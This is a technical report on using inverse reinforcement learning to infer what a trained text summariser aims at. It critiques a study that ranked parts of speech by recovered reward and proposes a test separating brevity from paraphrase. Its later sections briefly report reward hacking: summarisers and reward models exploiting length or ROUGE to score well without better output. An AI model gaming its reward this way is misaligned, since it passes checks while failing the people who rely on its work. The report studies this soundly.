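If an expert always takes the best action, we can infer almost nothing from its behaviour about the rewards in states it avoids. Skalse and colleagues show that these rewards can take any values that don't make entering those states worthwhile. For example, if a summariser never opens with "Purple", drafts that begin that way could have very high rewards, as long as the penalty for writing "Purple" outweighs them.

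Under the maximum-entropy model every word has some probability, so unlimited data would leave gaps only at unreachable states. In practice, a million summaries are unlikely to include a word that the expert writes once in a billion. And a summariser that always outputs its most probable word produces the same data as a deterministic policy, whatever probabilities it calculates internally.

New articles are a bigger problem because the article is part of the state, so a draft about one article can never become a draft about another. Skalse and colleagues point out that when the reachable states in a new setting are very different from those in the old one, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a recovered reward will predict a summariser's choices on an article outside the data. It will only if its features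 or its network generalise correctly, which researchers have to test.

### Why a state-only reward doesn't settle the matter for text

Fu and colleagues tried to remove shaping by making AIRL's reward term g depend only on the state, and they proved that AIRL then recovers the true reward in decomposable environments. For text, by this report's own derivation, the restriction doesn't rule out any reward functions, including shaped ones.

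A draft has exactly one possible predecessor, which we find by deleting the last word. Any reward for writing a word is therefore also a function of the resulting draft. So is the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because s′ determines s. Making g a function of the draft alone therefore can't prevent it from including shaping.

In fact, any g fits. Let g be the number of times the letter "e" occurs in the draft. At AIRL's optimum, f must equal log π_E(a|s), so we need

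h(s′) = (log π_E(a|s) + h(s) − g(s)) / γ

If h is zero for the blank page, the formula gives h for each one-word draft, then for each two-word draft, and so on to the finished texts. It assigns a value to each draft only once, so no two equations can conflict. The discriminator is then perfect, even though g only counts letters. In a maze, two corridors may lead to the same room and give two equations for that room's h. An arbitrary g would usually violate one of them, so the restriction can work there.

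Decomposability requires a chain of links between any two states, and it fails for the same reason. In text, links only join drafts with the same predecessor, such as "The council closed" and "The council shut", so no chain connects these to "The council" or "The mayor closed". In the proof of the recovery theorem, V − h must be the same across all linked states. In text, it can differ for each group of drafts with a common predecessor, which amounts to arbitrary shaping.

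The two-step example with A and B seemed to show the opposite only because h was set to zero once the text had ended. That condition made g 1.39 higher for the draft "A" than for "B". Without it, g could be zero everywhere, with h at −0.22 for "A" and −1.61 for "B" both before and after the end marker.

Keeping h at zero for finished texts does make g unique, apart from a constant for each article, if γ is 1 and the end marker can follow any draft. Write P(s) for the probability that the expert produces s as a complete summary, and s⁻ for s without its last word. When we add up f along a complete summary, h cancels except at the blank page. Comparing the sums for s and s⁻ gives

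g(s) = log P(s) − log P(s⁻)

But this g needn't be the expert's actual reward. Suppose the expert earns a score R only at the end marker. With β = 1, the formula becomes g(s) = R(s) − R(s⁻), the amount the last word adds to the score if the summary stops there. If "Council closed" scores 0.30 and "Council closed pool" scores 0.45, g gives the longer draft 0.15, although the expert earns nothing until the end. An expert that received these increments word by word would write the same summaries. The condition on h selects one of many equivalent rewards by convention.

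### When the expert doesn't follow the assumed model

So far we have assumed that the expert follows the maximum-entropy policy for some reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without such an assumption. It describes an agent by a reward and a "planner", a function that turns a reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. So if the planner could be anything, observing behaviour can't rule out any reward.

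An obvious reply is to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails because some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. Applied to a summariser that always makes the same choice in the same state, their three examples are:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always returns the summariser's policy;
- a reward of 1 for each word the summariser would actually write and 0 for any other, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
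- a reward of −1 for each word it would write and 0 for any other, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward.

Each pair needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code. No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler, because running its planner on its reward reproduces the policy. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds almost no complexity. For example, a summariser that aims at brevity is hardly simpler to describe than one that aims at length and always picks what it rates worst. Armstrong and Mindermann present parts of this argument as semi-formal because they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language.

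One could also observe the expert in several environments. Cao and colleagues show that, under the maximum-entropy assumption, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines a shared reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this fails only if one shaping term for the first environment and another for the second make the two rewards identical.

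Text always follows the same rule for adding words, so different environments are hard to find, but different discount factors would work in principle. Let Φ and Ψ be the potentials for discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. At the end marker the shaping terms are −Φ(s) and −Ψ(s), so the potentials must agree on every draft that can end. For any other word, the terms then match only if γ₁Φ(s′) = γ₂Φ(s′), which makes the potential zero on every draft except the blank page. A developer who trained two summarisers with different discount factors could therefore recover the reward of each word, up to a constant per article for the first word. This would require both summarisers to pursue the same reward, which the developer can't assume. It also wouldn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because a planner that ignores the reward can fit an agent's behaviour in any number of environments.

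A better reply for artificial agents is that the developer knows how the model was trained. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions they can't get from observation alone, and the training code is a reasonable source of them. For instance, the training algorithm makes words more likely when they lead to high scores, so a planner that picks the worst option is implausible. The code is good evidence about how the training reward influenced the policy, but weaker evidence about the objective the policy pursues, which may differ from that reward.

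An assumed model can also mislead when it is roughly right. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analyse this problem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). For example, suppose an expert's first word commits it to either a 30-word or a 60-word summary, all the reward comes at the end, and the expert chooses each length half the time. If its discount factor is 1, the two summaries earn the same reward. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would wrongly infer that the longer one earns about 35% more, to make up for the longer wait.

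More data wouldn't correct this error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's rates also hold when the model is wrong, but the estimate then converges on the best-fitting reward among those considered. The analyst would become more certain of a reward that the expert doesn't have.

### Habits from the reference policy

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often depart from the plain maximum-entropy model in a known way. Their training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, written π₀. *TreeBoN* (2024) gives the usual objective for RLHF, which for one article is

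E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own summaries, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. We can rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is best when π equals π*. So if training succeeds completely, the expert's policy π_E is π*, and

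log π_E(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + R(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Standard maximum-entropy IRL has no term for π₀, the policy before reinforcement learning, so the reward it infers also includes preferences that policy already had. Suppose the summariser chooses between a copied summary and a reworded one, with β = 1. It strongly favoured copying before reinforcement learning, and the training reward then gave one point for rewording.

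| Quantity | Copied summary | Reworded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Training reward | 0 | 1 |
| Probability under the expert | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Log-probability under the expert | −0.26 | −1.46 |
| Log-ratio of expert to reference policy | −0.16 | 0.84 |

The expert still copies most of the time. Its log-probability is 1.20 higher for the copied summary than for the reworded one, which would appear as a preference for copying in standard AIRL. But the log-ratio, log(π_E/π₀), is higher for the reworded summary by exactly 1, the true difference in training reward. As usual, the reward is still determined only up to a constant for each article.

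The log-ratio leaves the reward for each individual token ambiguous. TreeBoN restates a result that a single token's log-ratio acts as an implicit reward or advantage and doesn't change under reward shaping, so many different per-token rewards lead to the same log-ratios. If the reward arrives only at the end, the log-ratios over the opening of a response add up to the change in expected final reward, divided by β. A token with a high log-ratio may therefore have received no reward itself and only made a good ending more likely.

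An observer needs the reference policy to calculate the log-ratio, and β to express the result in the units of the training reward. The formula is exact only if training reached its optimum. Otherwise the log-ratio describes whatever training changed, including side effects that did not increase the reward. The log-ratio is the better guide to what reinforcement learning added, but predicting what this summariser will write also requires accounting for the tendency to copy that it had before reinforcement learning.

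## What did the summariser experiment do and find?

Xie and colleagues trained a summariser to increase its ROUGE score, used AIRL to infer a reward from the summaries it wrote, and averaged that reward for each kind of word. They found that possessive words such as "whose" and "his" scored highest, and concluded that the summariser prefers pronouns to nouns. The results don't support this conclusion. The novice imitated the expert poorly, the word scores may mostly reflect English grammar, and Xie and colleagues didn't compare the recovered reward with ROUGE.

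### How the expert learned from ROUGE

The articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard dataset that pairs news stories with human-written summaries. Xie and colleagues used 287,113 pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. Their expert contains two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one word at a time while keeping a running memory. One reads the article and the other writes the summary. At each step, one attention mechanism lets the writing network focus on different parts of the article, and a second lets it use what it has already written.

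Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had introduced this design to stop summarisers from repeating themselves. They trained it with a "self-critical" loss, which other researchers had developed for a method that they tested on image captions. Xie and colleagues used the same loss:

L = (R(ŷ) − R(y)) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the article and R is the ROUGE score. The model writes two summaries of each article. It samples each word of y from its own probabilities, and for ŷ it always takes the most probable word. The sum is the log-probability of y.

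Training minimises L. Suppose ŷ scores 0.40 and y scores 0.45. The factor in front of the sum is then −0.05, so L falls when the words of y become more probable. If y scores only 0.30, the factor is 0.10, and L falls when they become less probable. According to *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (2018), which applies nearly the same loss to another summariser, subtracting R(y) from R(ŷ) reduces variance, so the updates depend less on which summary happens to be sampled.

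The factor is the same for every word of y, so if the summary as a whole scores higher than ŷ, the word "the" gets as much credit as the word "pool".

This loss does not reward readability. Paulus and colleagues took a model already trained to predict the words of human-written summaries, then trained it further on either ROUGE alone or a mixture of ROUGE and word prediction. Training on ROUGE alone gave a higher ROUGE-1 score (41.16 against 39.87), but human raters gave its summaries 4.18 out of 10 for readability, against 7.04 for the mixture. The most common fault was short, truncated sentences towards the end. One summary that scored 50 on ROUGE-1 ended with stray words such as "In" and "And". When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead of ROUGE-L, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length.

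A global explanation of a summariser should reveal tendencies like these. The loss Xie and colleagues give contains only the ROUGE term, so their expert may have had similar tendencies, but they don't report readability ratings or summary lengths.

### From summaries to word scores

The novice had the same architecture as the expert but started untrained. Xie and colleagues trained it against a discriminator with the AIRL procedure, using a neural network for each of g and h. They then ran the expert's summaries through the finished discriminator, which gave each word a raw score r, and applied a softmax within each summary:

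score of word t = exp(rₜ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ)

This makes all the scores positive, and the scores in any one summary add up to 1.

Next, they labelled each word with one of the 36 parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a standard scheme for English grammar, and averaged the scores for each part of speech. The ten highest, in order, were:

1. possessive wh-pronouns ("whose")
2. possessive pronouns ("his", "their")
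3. superlative adverbs ("most")
4. determiners ("the")
5. modal verbs ("might")
6. symbols
7. adverbs
8. singular nouns
9. plural nouns
10. wh-adverbs ("when")

They also calculated the normalised mutual information between the scores and three properties of the words. This measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.42 for how often the word appears in the expert's summaries, 0.24 for its length in letters (which they call its complexity), and 0.20 for its part of speech.

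Xie and colleagues offer three statements as examples of what their method can tell people about the model:

- It prefers pronouns to nouns.
- Possessive wh-pronouns are its most rewarding and most preferred choice in this dataset.
- A word's length has slightly more to do with its reward than its part of speech does, and therefore has more influence on the model's decisions.

### How well did the novice imitate the expert?

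ROUGE-1 counts matching words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The table gives the results for the expert and the novice. For comparison, it also includes BART, a strong summariser that Xie and colleagues include in their results, and a simple baseline, reported by Paulus and colleagues, that copies the first three sentences of the article.

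| Score | Expert | Novice | BART | First three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 42.80 | 14.21 | 44.16 | 39.2 |
| ROUGE-2 | 19.12 | 8.23 | 21.28 | 15.7 |
| ROUGE-L | 27.96 | 8.11 | 40.90 | 35.5 |

Xie and colleagues describe the expert as close to the state of the art. This is fair for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but the expert's ROUGE-L score is 13 points below BART's. The gap may come from the scoring software, since ROUGE-L has two versions that can give quite different results for multi-sentence summaries.

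The novice's ROUGE-1 is a third of the expert's. A perfect imitator would match the expert's score, so the novice clearly writes very different summaries. Xie and colleagues say that it reproduced the expert's behaviour about as well as AIRL and IRL usually do. But in Ho and Ermon's locomotion tasks, the related method GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Summarisation is probably much harder to imitate, because a novice that starts from nothing has to choose among 50,000 words at every step. That difficulty explains the failure but doesn't make the recovered reward any more reliable.

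The novice may have done badly because the discriminator's reward was wrong, or because the reward was right and the novice failed to learn from it. The reported scores don't show which. Xie and colleagues also don't report the novice's score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the discriminator's reward.

A poor novice can also limit what the discriminator learns. The proofs about AIRL apply when the novice has become identical to the expert. If the novice still writes garbled text, the discriminator can tell the two apart by rejecting the garbled text, without learning why the expert chose one sensible summary over another.

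### What a word's score measures

Xie and colleagues say that they analyse the discriminator's output, but they use the name "discriminator" for both D and f. In AIRL these are different quantities, and the reward that trains the novice, f − log π, is a third. Even with perfect training, the choice would matter a great deal:

| Raw score r | Value once the novice matches the expert | Score after the softmax |
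|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 for every word | The same for every word in a summary |
| f − log π | 0 for every word | The same for every word in a summary |
| f | Log of the probability the expert gave the word | Proportional to that probability |

So if the raw score is D or f − log π, perfect training would leave no differences between words to analyse, and any that do appear reflect the novice's remaining faults. In the earlier example of a choice between A and B, B had the higher D when the novice wrote it too rarely. "Whose" could likewise have scored highest simply because the novice hardly ever wrote it.

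If the raw score is f, perfect training would make each word's score a measure of how predictable the word was. Suppose a summary has three words, to which the expert gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Their scores, scaled to sum to 1, would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Grammar often makes a word predictable whatever the writer is trying to achieve. For instance, most writers of English follow "one of" with "the", "his" or something similar. Determiners and possessives could therefore score highly for almost any competent summariser.

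The softmax also distorts the ranking, because it makes scores depend on summary length. The average score in a summary is 1 divided by the number of words, which is 0.04 for 25 words and 0.02 for 50. A part of speech that occurs relatively often in short summaries will rank higher for that reason alone.

The softmax also removes the most useful information, because it sets every summary's total reward to 1 and leaves only each word's share of that total. Behaviour can at best determine the total, not the shares.

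### Does the summariser prefer pronouns?

Showing that a model prefers pronouns to nouns would require comparing the scores for a pronoun and a noun at the same point in the same summary, such as "it" and "inspectors" after "The council closed the pool because". Xie and colleagues score only the words that the expert wrote, each at a different point, so their averages don't compare the options the expert had.

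The paper's own ranking also contradicts the statement for the most ordinary pronouns. Personal pronouns such as "he", "she" and "they" have a separate label in the Penn Treebank, and that label isn't in the top ten, so they must rank below both singular and plural nouns. The two kinds of pronoun that rank above nouns are possessives, which usually come before a noun ("his car") rather than replace it.

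The claim about possessive wh-pronouns is based on one word, because "whose" is the only common word with that label. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the expert wrote it or a margin of error for its average. "Most preferred" also can't mean "most often chosen", since nouns are far more common than "whose" in news summaries.

They computed the averages in two ways and report that both gave the same ranking. One is an ordinary average, the total score for a part of speech divided by the number of times it occurs. The other is meant to stop common words from dominating. It averages the scores for each distinct word, adds up these averages, and divides by the number of times the part of speech occurs. The natural divisor would be the number of distinct words, so the matching rankings offer little reassurance.

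With the formula as given, the two methods should often disagree. As an invented example, suppose "whose" occurs 100 times with an average score of 0.02, and singular nouns occur 10,000 times, with 2,000 distinct nouns that each average 0.015. The second method gives 0.02 for "whose" and 0.015 for nouns. The first gives 0.0002 for "whose" and 0.003 for nouns, which reverses the order. A part of speech with only one word would always be heavily penalised under the first method, so it is surprising that "whose" came top under both. One possible explanation is that the code differed from the formula.

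The training reward also shows no sign of such a preference. ROUGE-1 gives a matching "whose" the same credit as a matching "pool". A ROUGE-trained policy might still learn to favour certain parts of speech because they are easier to match, but an analyst would have to show this by comparing the policy with one not trained on ROUGE.

### Does word length influence its choices?

For two quantities X and Y, mutual information is

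I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when X and Y are independent. It is never negative, so it can't indicate the direction of a relationship. The figure of 0.24 would be consistent with higher scores for short words, for long words, or for words of middling length. A reader who wants to know whether the summariser likes long words learns nothing from it.

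The figure also does not show that length influences anything. Common words tend to be short, so a reward that depended only on how common a word is would still have nonzero mutual information with length. The same is true of part of speech, since nearly all determiners are short. One could separate these influences by comparing long and short words of the same frequency and part of speech. A better test would be to change the word and see how the policy responds.

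The comparison between 0.24 and 0.20 is also unreliable. The scores are continuous, so calculating mutual information requires grouping them into ranges or using some other approximation, and the result depends on that choice. If each score had its own range, knowing the score would identify the word exactly, and the raw mutual information would only measure how varied each characteristic is. Xie and colleagues don't describe how they grouped the scores, and they report only one set of figures, so we can't tell whether a second training run would produce the same order.

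### The missing comparisons

Xie and colleagues state that the discriminator "captures the training objective", but they didn't test this, although they had everything they needed to compare the recovered reward with the training reward. They could have sampled several of the expert's summaries of each article, added up the raw rewards in each summary, and checked whether the summaries with higher totals also had higher ROUGE scores. The match couldn't be perfect, because ROUGE depends on a human-written summary that neither the expert nor the discriminator sees, so a recovered reward could at best predict the ROUGE score from the article and the draft. But even a weak correlation would have been informative.

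A mismatch would have needed careful interpretation, because the expert may not have learned to pursue ROUGE. The self-critical loss also has no entropy bonus, so there is no particular reason to expect the expert to follow the maximum-entropy policy that AIRL assumes.

The study also lacks a control. Running the same analysis on an untrained model would show what the procedure produces from noise, and running it on the summariser before reinforcement learning would show which tendencies came from ordinary language learning. If either analysis also ranked "whose" and "his" highest, ROUGE training could not be the explanation. Human-written summaries would also help show how much of the ranking reflects ordinary English usage.

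Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made both kinds of comparison for language models trained to avoid toxic language. They used a different IRL method, contrasting the trained models' outputs with outputs from before reinforcement learning, and compared the recovered reward with the known one.

### Brevity and paraphrase

The study doesn't measure how long the summaries are or how much they paraphrase. The "complexity" figure concerns the number of letters in a word, which is unrelated to the number of words in a summary. We also can't tell from a word's part of speech whether it was copied from the article. For example, "whose" could be part of a copied sentence or a new one.

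In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues (2018) had already measured paraphrase by the phrases in a summary that don't occur in the article, and noted that existing summarisers produced few of them. The training reward gives some reason to expect few here too. The lecture slides *neural abstractive summarization* say that ROUGE doesn't tolerate rephrasing and favours copying, partly because the first three sentences of a news story already score so well. The expert might therefore aim at neither brevity nor paraphrase, but Xie and colleagues report nothing that would settle this.

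### The authors' defence and later work

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that IRL methods only partly achieve the expert's performance, and that theirs applies only to tasks that can be framed as reinforcement learning, but they believe the advantages outweigh the difficulties of training. They also point out that their aim was to introduce a way of interpreting models, not a better summariser. That is a good answer to complaints about the expert's ROUGE score, but not about the novice's, because the novice's score is their only evidence that the discriminator learned a useful reward.

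They suggest two uses for the method. It could identify general principles behind the decisions of a model nobody understands, and it could let researchers check a model against expectations they already have. The second use is risky without controls, because a researcher who expects good summaries to contain pronouns might find the ranking reassuring even if grammar alone produced it.

They also call the method "inherently interpretable" because its rewards for individual transitions are easy to understand. By contrast, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) say in *GRACE* that traditional IRL yields black-box rewards that are hard to interpret and debug. They instead use a language model to write the reward as code, which people can read and check. In the summariser study, the readable part was the ranking of parts of speech, which could reveal tendencies only in the features the analysts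 had chosen to measure.

There appears to be no published replication of the experiment, and nobody seems to have used the same procedure to explain another summariser. In the closest later work on summarisation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022) inferred a reward from human-written summaries to train better summarisers rather than explain an existing one. They built the reward from sub-rewards that they had chosen in advance as important for summarisation, and reported better results than with either ordinary supervised training or reinforcement learning.

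## Could the method tell whether a summariser aims at brevity or at paraphrase?

The form of AIRL that Xie and colleagues used could not answer this question, because they scored single words and did not measure the summaries' length or how much the summaries copied from the source text. A modified version probably could, but the analyst would need the reference policy, a reward with separate terms for brevity and paraphrase, and evidence that the method gives the right answer for summarisers trained on a known reward. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a summariser, but several studies have carried out parts of it.

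### Measuring the two properties

We can measure brevity by dividing the number of words in the summary by the number in the article, so a lower ratio means a briefer summary. A word count alone would be worse, because a 60-word summary is long for a 200-word article and short for a 2,000-word one. We can measure paraphrase by the share of adjacent word pairs in the summary that don't occur in the article. For the ten-word article "The council closed the pool on Monday after a leak", the summary "The council closed the pool" has a length ratio of 0.5 and no new pairs. The summary "Local authorities have shut the public baths" has a ratio of 0.7, and all six of its pairs are new.

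Counting word pairs, rather than single words or longer sequences, affects how much of a summary appears to be new. Fu, Xiong and Dong report that in the human-written summaries of CNN/Daily Mail, about 21% of single words do not appear in the source article, compared with 58% of word pairs and 84% of four-word sequences. An analyst who chose the sequence length after seeing the results could make the same summariser appear to copy or to paraphrase.

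New wording in a summary can also come from invented content, so a measure of paraphrase needs to be paired with an accuracy check. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, looked at 20 cases from CNN/Daily Mail in which their labellers strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. Ten of those human summaries contained information that wasn't in the article.

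### Why ordinary summaries confound them

Short summaries tend to be reworded. A writer who fits two sentences into one usually needs a new construction, and even deleting words creates new word sequences. For example, "The council closed the pool after a leak" uses only the article's words in their original order, but the pair "pool after" is new, so one of its seven word pairs counts as paraphrase.

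Whole datasets have the same pattern. On CNN/Daily Mail, Stiennon and colleagues found that an article's first three sentences, used as a summary, average 475 characters and are entirely copied. The human-written summaries average 314 characters and share only 37% of their word pairs with the article. A summariser that moves from the first style towards the second both becomes briefer and copies less.

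Suppose a summariser earns one point for rewording and nothing for brevity, and that 80% of its short summaries are reworded but only 20% of its long ones. Its short summaries then earn 0.6 points more on average, so an analyst who measured only length would conclude that it aims at brevity. An analyst who measured both properties could avoid this mistake by comparing reworded with copied summaries of the same length, given enough short copied summaries and long reworded ones. In an ordinary linear regression, if two features have a correlation of 0.9, estimating their weights to a given precision takes about five times as many summaries as if they were uncorrelated.

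Training for brevity can even produce new wording by accident. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a model trained with a length penalty to summarise job advertisements. The paper reports that the summariser tended to write in English even when the advertisement was in another language, probably because the reward model had learned from English descriptions. Nearly every word pair in such a summary is absent from the advertisement, although the developers did not reward paraphrase.

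### Four kinds of summary

Suppose we sort summaries from an expert and from the reference policy into the same four kinds. The table gives the probability of each kind under both policies, the logarithm of the expert's probability, and the log-ratio of the expert's probability to the reference policy's.

| Kind of summary | Expert | Reference policy | Log-probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
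| Short, paraphrased | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.734 | 0.182 |
| Short, copied | 0.32 | 0.40 | −1.139 | −0.223 |
| Long, paraphrased | 0.12 | 0.10 | −2.120 | 0.182 |
| Long, copied | 0.08 | 0.10 | −2.526 | −0.223 |

If we look at the expert alone, a short summary is four times as likely as a long one of the same style, which gives brevity a weight of log 4, or 1.39. A paraphrased summary is 1.5 times as likely as a copied one of the same length, which gives paraphrase a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. Brevity therefore seems to matter more than three times as much as paraphrase.

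The log-ratio gives the opposite result. It is the same for short and long summaries, so training added no preference for brevity. The expert writes short summaries four times out of five, but the reference policy already did. The log-ratio is 0.41 higher for paraphrased summaries, so the expert's whole preference for paraphrase comes from training. The brevity weight of 1.39 is still the right one for predicting what the expert will write.

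Detecting a weight on paraphrase would take a fairly large sample. With 100 summaries from each model, the standard error of the paraphrase weight is about 0.29, so a true value of 0.41 could easily be mistaken for zero. With 1,000 from each, the standard error falls to about 0.09.

The example also makes the reading without a reference policy look better than it is, because it treats each kind of summary as a single option. Standard AIRL scores individual texts, and at its optimum a text's total reward is its log-probability under the expert, plus a constant for the article, so every extra word lowers the total. If the average log-probability of a word is −1.2 (a typical probability of about 0.3), thirty extra words lower it by 36 points, even if the expert writes both lengths equally often. Standard AIRL would therefore infer a strong preference for brevity from almost any summariser. The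 log-ratio largely cancels this effect, because extra words lower the log-probability under both models.

### Length can change without a reward for it

The log-ratio also includes side effects of training. For example, a discount factor below 1 can shorten summaries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes such a discount factor as itself a preference for brevity.

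The training algorithm can also affect length. GRPO trains a language model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on generated code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. A summariser trained with GRPO might therefore grow wordier even if its reward ignores length.

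A model's outputs can also become much shorter when its training doesn't reward brevity. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded only for reaching the right verdict on a piece of content. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. An analyst who inferred a preference for brevity would describe this model's behaviour correctly but misidentify its training reward.

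### Learning weights for named rewards

The nearest real work on summarisation is by Fu, Xiong and Dong, whose reward is a weighted sum of four components:

- ROUGE-L, the overlap with the human-written summary;
- novelty, based on word sequences that aren't in the article;
- coverage, the rate at which the summary's words overlap with the article's;
- compression ratio, the summary's length relative to the article's.

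Maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights, starting from equal values. Each update compares 100 human-written summaries with 100 from the model, and raises the weight of a component if the human summaries score higher on it. The model then trains on the new reward, and the two steps alternate. The weights therefore describe how people summarise, but the same procedure could explain a model if its outputs replaced the human summaries.

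The table gives their results on CNN/Daily Mail for a small version of BART. The supervised model learned to predict the words of human summaries, and the other two were trained further, one on ROUGE and one on the inferred reward.

| Source of summaries | ROUGE-L | Novelty | Coverage | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 78.02 | 83.99 | 13.48 |
| Supervised model | 39.01 | 14.07 | 99.24 | 15.22 |
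| Trained on ROUGE | 41.87 | 25.97 | 98.83 | 16.41 |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 42.19 | 58.78 | 96.72 | 13.81 |

Training on the inferred reward brought the model's summaries close to the length of human ones and more than halfway to the human level of novelty. Some of that novelty may be made-up content, since the model scored 57 on FactCC, an automatic check of factual consistency, while the supervised model scored 83. But the human summaries scored only 41, so FactCC may partly penalise rewording.

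The row for ROUGE is relevant to the 2022 study, which used the same dataset and nearly the same loss. ROUGE training lengthened summaries from 79 words to 86 and nearly doubled their novelty. If Xie and colleagues' summariser changed in the same way, ROUGE training gave it a mild tendency to paraphrase and no tendency towards brevity. However, this is a guess based on a different network, which started from a much stronger pretrained model.

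The learned weights are hard to interpret. Fu, Xiong and Dong plot them over the course of training but give no final values. The weights for ROUGE and novelty stayed positive on both CNN/Daily Mail and WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, while the weight for coverage declined. The meaning of the weight on compression is also unclear. They describe this component as keeping the summary's length ratio similar to the human one, so a positive weight would favour the human length, not brevity. But if they had scored closeness to the human summary, the human summary would always have scored highest, and the updates could not have lowered the weight for coverage. The decline therefore suggests that they scored the raw quantities, unless they rescaled the weights. The raw length ratio is more useful for explaining a summariser, because its weight shows directly whether the reward favours shorter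 summaries.

### What human feedback did to length

RLHF gives some idea of which way length moves in practice. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained summarisers to increase its score. When they applied these to CNN/Daily Mail without further training, the summaries were longer than those of the supervised models they had started from:

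| Model size | Characters before and after RLHF | Copied word pairs before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 138 and 166 | 59.5% and 64.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 127 and 175 | 56.9% and 51.2% |

The same training procedure made both models' summaries longer, but the smaller model copied more from the source and the larger one copied less. So length and copying can change independently.

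Stiennon and colleagues also found that the reward model was more biased towards length than people were. They had labellers make small changes that improved a summary, and other people judged the result. The larger reward model preferred the improved summary 89% of the time when the edit made it longer, about as often as people did, but only 66% of the time when the edit made it shorter, compared with 76% for people. (Their main text gives 62.6% for the shorter edits.)

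*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports similar growth in length, from 132 characters for a supervised summariser to 161 with human feedback and 164 with feedback from another AI model. One way to reduce the effect is to change the labellers' instructions. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers asked labellers to judge how well each summary used its length, and then found no significant effect of length on quality.

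*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from length, in question answering and dialogue but not summarisation. The study sorted responses by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained for a set of general questions, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

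They then trained models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. A simulated judge preferred these models to the supervised ones about as often as it preferred models trained with ordinary RLHF, for instance 56% against 58% of the time on the general questions. The length-trained models also beat a baseline that took the longest of eight supervised responses, even where that baseline's answers were longer, so the training had evidently changed other features of the responses too.

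Later work means that an analyst can no longer assume that RLHF makes a model wordier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found biases in both directions when it tested five reward models on school mathematics. The study used a language model to make correct answers wordier, from 171 words on average to 477, while keeping them correct. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer, probably because their developers had filtered the training data to remove the preference for length.

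### A test that could decide the question

A sound test would combine these pieces and settle its measures in advance.

1. Write the reward with named components, R = w₁ × brevity + w₂ × paraphrase + w₃ × coverage of the news + w₄ × accuracy, and put each measure on a common scale. Without the last two, the fit might credit brevity or paraphrase with a preference for informative or accurate summaries.
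2. Collect several summaries of each article from the expert and from the reference policy, and fit the weights to the difference between them.
3. On new articles, build matched pairs that differ in one property, such as a short copied and a short reworded summary with the same facts. Check whether the fitted reward and the expert's log-ratio favour the same member of each pair.
4. Train control models from the same reference policy with the same algorithm. Reward one for brevity, another for paraphrase, and a third for something unrelated to either. Apply the whole method to each without telling the analyst which is which.
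5. Use the fitted reward, together with the reference policy, to predict the expert's choices on held-out articles where brevity and paraphrase conflict.
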